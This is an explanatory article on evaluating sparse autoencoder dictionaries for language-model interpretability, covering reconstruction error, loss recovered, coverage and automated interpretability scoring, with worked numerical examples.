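# Benchmarks for whether a sparse dictionary has captured a language model's concepts

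## What a sparse dictionary is, and what it would mean for it to capture a model's concepts

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers use to break down a neural network's internal activity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation may hold thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything a person could name. A good dictionary should make the activation understandable by rewriting it as a sum of a few entries, such as some amount of the entry for Arabic script plus some amount of the entry for dates. Researchers usually learn the entries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a very large set.

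Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to establish whether a dictionary's entries match them. Researchers instead grade dictionaries by indirect measurements, such as how closely the weighted sum of entries matches the original vector, or how well a written description of an entry predicts where it is active. A dictionary can do well on many of these measurements and still have no entry for something the model clearly represents.

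Large laboratories still train such dictionaries, but with less ambition than before. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of five Google models of up to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven Qwen models and used them to steer outputs, classify toxic text and correct faults in training. But Google DeepMind reported in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that its interpretability team now gives fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from decomposing whole models to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

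### Overlapping directions

Neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, are the obvious units to study in a network, but they can be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found this in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, where one neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap.

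Three concepts can share two dimensions if they are represented by arrows 120 degrees apart. For example, Arabic script could be (1, 0), dates (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code (−0.5, −0.87). When a token involves only one of these concepts, the activation lies along that concept's arrow, so the concept can be identified. When a token involves both Arabic script and a date, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), which points directly away from the arrow for code, and the two numbers alone are no longer enough to determine which concepts produced them. The arrangement works well as long as such collisions are rare, which requires concepts to be sparse, meaning that any one token involves few of them.

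Recovering the concepts from the compressed vector is a compressed sensing problem, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. A stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model cannot use, whereas an SAE has roughly the same architecture as the layers it analyses, and so roughly the same power.

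By late 2026 the superposition hypothesis is in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples of superposition in image models, and that most neurons in modern networks are interpretable as they are. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron values on each pass through a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. If they are right, there is less reason to learn a dictionary. But researchers would still have to test whether each concept has a neuron from which a person could read it. Reconstruction accuracy can't show this, because the full set of a layer's neurons reproduces that layer exactly by definition.

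### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper behind the standard public test suite, write the basic design as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

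where $W_E$ and $W_D$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ belongs to one unit of the dictionary. Many papers call these units "features", and use the same word for whatever the model represents. McDougall and colleagues call them latents to keep the two apart. A latent has an activation value on each input, which is its entry in $h$, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, which is its column of $W_D$.

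Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a large number of activations (eight billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activation values multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$, so every active latent adds to the loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large $\lambda$ drives more values to zero but loses information, while a small one gives a closer reconstruction but leaves many latents active at once, which makes them harder to interpret.

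We can build a dictionary small enough to compute by hand by using the three arrows as the columns of the decoder and the rows of the encoder, with offsets of zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. A token of Arabic script with strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A token with Arabic script and a date, each at strength 1, has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two correct latents are active, but at half strength, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.35. Reconstruction is worse for the second token even though the dictionary contains every concept in the example.

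Later designs change how values are set to zero. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each input, and BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest across a whole batch. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope 2, set values below a learned threshold to zero, and their loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total size. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained so that nested parts of the dictionary can each reconstruct the input alone.

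In all these designs, the loss rewards close reconstruction from few latents, and no term in it refers to concepts. Researchers hope that latents will match concepts as a by-product. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary of infinite width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each time, yet reveal nothing about the model. Training for sparsity can also lead a general latent to stay inactive on cases that a narrower latent already handles, a fault called feature absorption.

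### Width, dead latents and splitting

A dictionary's width is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and the SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 latents to about a million. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In the two-token example above, L0 is 1.5. McDougall and colleagues aimed for values between 10 and 150.

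A dictionary's width overstates how many usable latents it has, because some never fire. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead, meaning that they fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The team had tried to prevent this by resetting idle latents during training to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. The Qwen Team instead added a term to the loss and had almost no dead latents. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their later analyses, which is reasonable for judging the latents that work, but it means that their readability results describe only the remaining 3,636.

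More width also changes what the live latents represent. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. For example, in a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that seemed to fire on all base64 text, which encodes binary data as strings of letters and digits. At 4,096 latents they found three: one fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to readable text. At 16,384 latents there were many more.

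The narrower latents reflect real distinctions in the model. For example, the latent for digits lowers the probability that another digit follows, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of units, and that a smaller dictionary represents roughly the same things more coarsely. On that view, the 512-latent dictionary summarises base64 adequately, but one could equally argue that it misses the model's distinction between encoded text and other encoded data.

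### Coverage, latent quality and sufficiency

A claim that a dictionary has captured a model's concepts can refer to any of three properties. Coverage is the share of the model's concepts for which the dictionary has a usable latent or small set of latents. Latent quality is how cleanly each latent matches one concept. Sufficiency is whether the model would behave the same if the dictionary's reconstructions replaced its activations, and it involves no judgement about individual latents.

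Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition. People should be able to interpret when each unit fires and how it affects later computation, and the units together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. The first two conditions concern latent quality and the third concerns sufficiency. Later in the paper, they raise coverage among the questions they felt least able to answer. If there is a definite set of units to find, they ask, "what fraction have we discovered?"

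The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer with eight dimensions holds forty concepts in superposition, and several teams each train a dictionary of ten latents on it.

The first team gets one clean latent for each of the ten most common concepts, which together account for 90% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The second team's latents are just as clean but match the ten rarest concepts, which account for 2%. The third team sets the sparsity penalty too low. Eight of its latents copy the eight coordinates of the activation, with an offset to keep the values positive, and the other two are dead. Its reconstruction is exact, but its latents are no more readable than raw coordinates. In the fourth team's dictionary, each latent fires on a family of four related concepts, and the reconstruction keeps, say, 70% of the layer's contribution.

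| Dictionary | Clean latents | Concepts covered | Contribution preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten commonest concepts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 90% |
| Ten rarest concepts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 2% |
| Copied coordinates | 0 of 8 live | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Ten families of four | 0 or 10 of 10 | 0 or 40 of 40 | 70% |

A reviewer who reads latents one by one would rate the first two dictionaries as perfect, and could not tell that each is missing thirty concepts. Checking only the model's predictions would favor the copied coordinates. A larger dictionary can also cover every concept and still have mostly poor latents. For example, a dictionary of two hundred latents might have a clean one for each of the forty concepts and 160 that fire on no particular kind of input.

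A dictionary can also err in the opposite direction, by containing a latent for which the model has no concept. An SAE learns from activations, which reflect the statistics of the text as well as whatever the model does with it, so a latent could track a pattern in the text that the rest of the network never uses. To see how many of their latents might be like this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They put more weight on the latents' effects later in the model, which the dictionary's training cannot influence. When they ablated their original latent for Arabic script, setting it to zero, the model became worse at predicting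 Arabic characters, so it was evidently using that direction.

### Why coverage has no direct measurement

Computing coverage requires knowing how many concepts the model holds. Karvonen et al. and Shu et al. both start their accounts of evaluation by noting that nobody has ground-truth labels for what a language model represents. People can list the concepts they expect to find and look for those, but hardly anyone would have thought to list the distinction between kinds of base64 string.

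The activations do not determine the list either. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that different sets of concepts can generate exactly the same data. Its smallest example is a layer with two possible states, *u* and *v*, each occurring half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, the first always producing *u* and the second always producing *v*. In another, one concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces *u* in two cases out of three and *v* in the third, while the other concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces *v*. The state *u* still occurs half the time, since two-thirds of three-quarters is a half. But under the first explanation, observing *v* makes it certain which concept was present, while under the second, the two concepts are equally likely. More data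 of the same kind could not show which explanation is right. A unique answer requires assumptions about what concepts are like and how they combine, and much of the paper works out which assumptions suffice. Squires and Ravikumar also note that, in practice, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can return very different dictionaries.

Even if people could see all of a model's workings, they would disagree about how many concepts it has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. That is one concept if we count names, but two if we count what the names refer to. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined in one Qwen model have a single main job, but concedes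 that the exact figure depends on what one counts as "one thing". The same problem affects the fourth dictionary in the table, which covers all the layer's concepts if there are ten and none of them if there are forty. No experiment on the dictionary will determine which number is right.

Even without knowing how many concepts the model has, we can test how any benchmark responds when a dictionary loses one. We delete the latent, or small set of latents, for a concept that the model certainly holds, and see whether the score changes. In the first dictionary of the table, deleting one latent lowers coverage from ten concepts in forty to nine. The average quality of the latents stays perfect because it is now taken over the remaining nine. Sufficiency falls by whatever the lost concept contributed, which may be too little to notice if the concept is rare.

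In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent fires are Arabic, so the latent can be active on at most about 0.16% of all tokens. Deleting it would leave the reconstruction of more than 99.8% of tokens unchanged. The score on a benchmark that averages over ordinary text would barely change, but anyone using the latent to detect Arabic would lose their detector. A separate latent that fires on the Arabic prefix "al-", where the main one does not, would make up for a little of this loss.

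Researchers worry most about concepts that a dictionary never learned in training, and these are harder to detect than concepts deleted from it afterwards. A dictionary trained without room for a concept tends to cover it with a broader latent, as the 512-latent dictionary did with base64, which reduces the effect on reconstruction. Deletion leaves no such substitute, so a benchmark that cannot detect a deleted concept is unlikely to detect that one was never learned.

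## Reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions

Sufficiency is easier to measure than coverage or latent quality, because researchers can test it without deciding what any latent means. They compare the dictionary's reconstruction with the original activation, or they replace the activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

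### Squared error, explained variance and loss recovered

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. The raw number depends on how large a layer's activations are, so researchers usually compare it with the error of a trivial guess. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and divided its error by the error of always guessing the average activation, $\bar{x}$. Subtracting that ratio from one gives the explained variance:

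$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens. A dictionary that always returns the average activation scores 0, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 1.

The second kind of score uses the model's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen and colleagues define loss recovered as

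$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations of one layer, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. Suppose the three losses are 2.4, 2.6 and 12.0. The dictionary has then recovered (2.6 − 12.0)/(2.4 − 12.0) = 9.4/9.6, or 98%.

A poor dictionary can still score high on this scale because the zeroed-layer baseline is so weak. With a layer zeroed, the example model has a higher loss than a model that gives 50,000 possible tokens equal probability, which would have a loss of 10.8. A dictionary that raised the loss from 2.4 to 4.0 would still score 83%.

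Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline for this reason. Their own dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, but the model's loss was then what they would expect from one trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report this equivalent amount of compute, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute in the same family of models, which few outside the large laboratories can measure.

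Other researchers replace the activation with its average instead of with zeros, which raises the loss less. If that gave a loss of 6.0 in the example, the same reconstruction would score 94% instead of 98%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that scores with the two baselines are not comparable. Scores also cluster near the top of the range. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), ordinary dictionaries of about 16,000 latents all recovered 97–99% of the loss, although between 11% and 38% of their latents never fired.

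### The trade-off with sparsity

Any dictionary can reconstruct better if more of its latents fire, and Gao and colleagues note that the task becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the layer. To compare designs fairly, researchers therefore train each one several times at different sparsity levels and plot the error (or the loss recovered) against L0. One design outperforms another if it has less error at every L0.

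This curve became the standard way to evaluate new designs. It requires no labelled data and measures what training already optimises, so progress on it is steady and visible. The alternatives looked weaker because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish between architectures, and most other tests cover a single aspect of quality. Papers from 2026 still rely on it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, judge a new design mainly by its reconstruction curves and its share of dead latents. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports squared error, the rise in loss, the change in the model's output probabilities and the loss recovered relative to replacing activations with zeros. It adds a probing test only to check that better reconstruction has not reduced probe accuracy,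 and does not claim that its latents are easier to interpret.

The standard counterexample is the infinitely wide dictionary mentioned earlier, which needs only one active latent per input. For example, 36 latents spaced 10 degrees apart around a circle can approximate any two-dimensional activation with only the nearest one firing. That latent points within 5 degrees of the activation, so scaling it to the right length leaves a squared error of at most 0.8% of the activation's squared length. With an L0 of 1, this dictionary would beat almost any other on the trade-off curve, but its latents would be the same whatever the model had learned.

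This trick would need an impossible number of latents in a layer with thousands of dimensions. But a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from, so it can reduce the error without matching concepts any better. Gao and colleagues therefore say it is unfair to compare the squared error of dictionaries with different widths.

### Why rare concepts barely count

Suppose that an activation is a sum of concepts with nearly perpendicular directions. Concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and when present it adds a vector of length $s_i$. Perpendicular vectors contribute separately to squared length, so, apart from a small correction for the average activation,

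$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \approx \sum_i p_i s_i^2$$

A dictionary that reconstructs every concept except concept $i$ has an error of $p_i s_i^2$, so reconstruction error weights each concept by its frequency $p_i$ times its squared size $s_i^2$.

In ordinary text, the $r$-th most common word appears with a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r$. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 concepts of equal size whose frequencies follow the same rule. The total signal is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is 9.788. The first 1,000 terms add up to 7.485, so a dictionary that perfectly covers only the 1,000 most common concepts explains 7.485/9.788, or 76%, of the variance.

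| Commonest concepts covered | Coverage | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

A dictionary that covers a tenth of the concepts can thus score well on reconstruction. Deleting the latent for the concept at rank 5,000 would lower the explained variance by 0.002 percentage points.

Loss recovered also gives little weight to rare concepts, because it averages over all tokens. If a concept is present on one token in 10,000, and omitting it raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by 0.0001. On the scale from 2.4 to 12.0, that lowers the score by about 0.001 percentage points.

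The assumptions are crude, since real concepts differ in size and overlap. But experiments with artificial data also show a wide gap between reconstruction and recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features.

Size can distort the score even more than frequency can, because the formula squares size. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values cause a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variance but only 67.0% of the variance outside that direction.

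If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported figure. This factor is 33 in GPT-2, where $w$ is 97%, and about 890 in the Qwen model. The problem is milder in the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall figure.

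Leaving out the first token of each text lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in the Qwen model. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% for the Qwen model and by 0.8–4.9% for the others they tested.

### What the unexplained remainder contains

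Making dictionaries wider reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fit their results much better by assuming the error levels off at a positive value. Shi and colleagues quote a similar fit for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, in which the unexplained share of variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317). By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves 31% unexplained, one of about a million leaves 22%, and no width gets below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this minimum is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has measured, and that other methods might get below it.

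The million-latent dictionary in this formula explains 78% of the variance, close to the score of the invented dictionary that covers a tenth of the concepts. It may cover more than a tenth itself, because a dictionary can produce error even when it has a latent for every concept. In the earlier three-arrow example, the token with both Arabic and a date lost half its activation even though both correct latents fired.

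*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tries to separate these causes by modeling the error as a sum of three parts: concepts that the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no sparse dictionary could capture, and error that the dictionary itself introduces. A concept with no latent still has a direction in the activation, so a linear map from the activation should predict much of the error from omitting it. The error that the dictionary introduces should be harder to predict, because it comes from a nonlinear encoder.

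They fitted such maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, averaged over dimensions, and did worse for wider dictionaries. In the middle layers that they studied most closely, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as width grew, while the rest stayed about the same size for a given L0. One would expect this if the predictable part contained unlearned concepts, which a wider dictionary can capture, and the rest consisted mostly of errors that the dictionary itself introduces.

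A further experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. Engels and colleagues split the error of one SAE into the two parts, which were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

SAEs trained on narrower data also provide evidence of missing concepts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs from Google's earlier Gemma Scope release. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance, and a linear map could predict less of their reconstruction error. The general-purpose SAEs had probably used most of their latents for patterns that are common across all text. If their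 remaining error were mostly a dense component that no dictionary could learn, changing the training text should not have helped this much.

The remainder therefore probably contains both missing concepts and errors the dictionary introduces, but the proportions are uncertain. Shi and colleagues point out that an average over dimensions is not a share of the total error, and that being predictable does not make something a concept. Engels and colleagues checked their method on artificial activations with known omissions and added noise. It worked when they built the activations from an SAE's own latents, but not from random vectors. They also replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for better activation values. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the part they attribute mainly to the dictionary's errors hardly changed. If that part does consist of such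 errors, most of them do not come from the encoder computing poor activation values.

Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the added part. Larger dictionaries also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the average score hides passages that dictionaries of every size reconstruct poorly.

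### Equal error, different information

Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies this using linear readouts, which are weighted sums of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict a property of the text. It proves that squared error and L0 together do not determine which readouts the reconstruction preserves.

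Two dictionaries can have the same reconstruction error and sparsity but change different predictions. Suppose a layer produces only the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly. Another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input. But when we refit the readouts to the reconstructions, with the usual penalty on large weights, the first dictionary changes the predictions of the readout for the first activation, and the second dictionary changes those of the readout for the second.

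The same freedom exists in real models. Deshpande added a term to the training loss that penalises changes in what readouts predict, and trained three SAEs this way on GPT-2 small, each paired with an ordinary SAE. On average, these SAEs distorted readouts 10.6–11.4% less than the ordinary ones, with almost identical squared error and L0, but about a tenth of randomly chosen readouts were clearly more distorted.

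The new SAEs gave better readouts but did not improve every other measure. They disturbed the model's predictions slightly less than the ordinary SAEs did on natural text, but more on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Accuracy on that task was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a single pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, probes that used only five latents were slightly worse at detecting labelled concepts with the new SAE. This matters for coverage because information about a concept can survive in the reconstruction as a whole without being concentrated in a few latents that a person could use.

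Squared error is also a poor guide to which parts of an activation affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary dictionary devoted 593 latents to the direction with the highest variance, even though that direction had no effect on the model after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's outputs devoted two latents to it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in a Gemma 3 model and tests how well the effects of separate latents predict the effect of changing several together. Across three tasks, the correlation between unexplained variance and two measures of prediction error was never stronger than −0.11, so an SAE's reconstruction quality was almost no help in predicting how reliable its latents would be in combination.

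### What a poor score does establish

Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. It is necessary because reconstruction error can reveal omissions that other tests miss. A readability score covers only the latents that exist, and a test with labelled concepts covers only the concepts someone thought to label. Reconstruction error compares the dictionary with the whole activation, so any omission adds to it, including concepts no one has named. If the error is large, the dictionary either lacks concepts or represents them inaccurately, so it is not a full account of the layer. The GPT-4 dictionary is an example, because its 16 million latents did not preserve what the model had gained from most of its training compute.

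Small differences between good scores matter much less. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstruct slightly worse than competing SAEs but separate concepts better, so a researcher who chose by the trade-off curve alone would reject them.

Averaging only over text where a rare concept is common makes the scores more sensitive to that concept. On a sample of purely Arabic text, for example, losing the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found would count several hundred times as much as it does in an average over all their training text. But someone has to suspect that Arabic is missing before they will run that test, and the main attraction of reconstruction error was that it required no list of concepts to check.

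## Scores for how readable the latents are

Another way to avoid needing a list of concepts is to test whether a person could tell what each latent responds to. A dictionary has too many latents for people to check them all, so language models do most of the checking. One model describes a latent in words, and a second uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score, and a dictionary's score is the average over many latents.

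### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly, along with its activation on each token, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using only the description to predict its activation on every token of ten test passages. Because neurons fire rarely, five of these were among the neuron's strongest passages and five were random. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Scores were mostly low. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147.

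Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published two cheaper tests that ask the judge yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads the description and decides whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

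In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied these tests to dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. They showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages that activated a latent and asked it to describe the latent. In their main experiments, they tested each description on 100 activating passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 others. The median latent scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51.

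SAEBench uses a version of detection. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 non-dead latents and record where they fire in two million tokens of text. For each latent, a language model reads some of the passages that activate it most strongly and some that activate it less, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order. Two are among the strongest for that latent, two are sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten are random. The judge lists the passages it predicts will activate the latent, and the score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reuses this procedure and specifies that each passage is 21 tokens long and counts as active if the latent's activation exceeds 1% of its highest recorded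 value.

Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that answered "none" every time would score about 71%. A SAEBench score of 80% is therefore only about nine points above what an uninformative description could get.

More recent work has changed both the description and the test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, drop the description. Their evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength, and has to identify the fifth, the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to a model of molecular structure and counts a latent as interpretable if the evaluator finds the intruder at least half the time. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps the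 description but has an agent test and revise it, by default over three rounds.

### How a vague description gets a high score

Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and all of those passages are about chess openings. Suppose the explainer describes the latent as "text about games and sport". The description fits every passage that activates the latent, but it also fits 5% of ordinary text.

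If a latent activates on about one ordinary passage in 10,000, its description can score well and still be a poor predictor of where the latent activates. Say the description fits every passage that activates the latent, but also 5% of those that don't. On a test set that is half active and half random passages, a judge who applies the description perfectly gets all the active passages and 95% of the random ones right, for a score of 97.5%. But in 10,000 ordinary passages, about 500 fit the description, and only one of those, or 0.2%, activates the latent.

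In general, let $p$ be the share of passages that activate the latent, $r$ the share of those that fit the description, and $f$ the share of all other passages that fit it. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}, \qquad \text{share of fitting passages that activate the latent} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The latent's frequency, $p$, appears only in the second formula. Using a balanced test set removes $p$ from the score, even though $p$ largely determines how often the description will mislead someone reading ordinary text. In the table, $p$ stays at one in 10,000 and $r$ at 100%, while the description becomes increasingly specific.

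| Other text that fits the description | Score on a balanced test | Fitting passages that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.995% | 50% |

A tester would need about 10,000 random passages to expect one false match in the bottom row, but SAEBench uses only ten. For the chess latent, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten fits "games and sport", in which case the vague description gets full marks. A frequency of one in 10,000 is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that each latent is active on less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.

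In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in the GPT-2 XL descriptions. They took 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, placing them in the top 0.6%. For each one, they wrote new sentences containing words that fit the description, and also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the fitting words activated the neuron, and the description fitted only 50% of the text that activated it. They explain the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the test almost never reveals the mistake.

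If the test includes weak activations as well as strong ones, a high score shows that the passages activating a latent have recognizable content that is uncommon in ordinary text. This distinguishes the latent from one that fires on no particular kind of input, but the content need not be a single concept. One latent studied by Paulo and colleagues scored 0.93 on detection with a description that covered buffers, cushions, enthusiasts ("buffs") and the television character Buffy. When given only the strongest passages, the explainer described the latent as just the concept of a buffer, and the score fell to 0.74.

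A low score is harder to interpret, because the latent may respond to unrelated things or the explainer may have missed the pattern. For example, the explainer described one latent as prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity, and the detection score was 0.54. When it was instead given the passages that activated the latent most strongly, it described them as being about food, especially leftovers, and the score rose to 0.89.

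### Do the judges agree with people?

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that need less compute did much worse. One of them, which compares embeddings (numerical summaries) of the description and the passages, reached only 0.32.

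Agreement is higher when people and models do the same task. Paulo and Belrose tried the intruder task themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and found 65% of the intruders. Their accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On a set of 40 latents, two human raters' accuracies had a correlation of 0.87. The choice of model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely more than chance. The samples are small and the raters had designed the test, but the results suggest that a capable model can substitute for a human rater.

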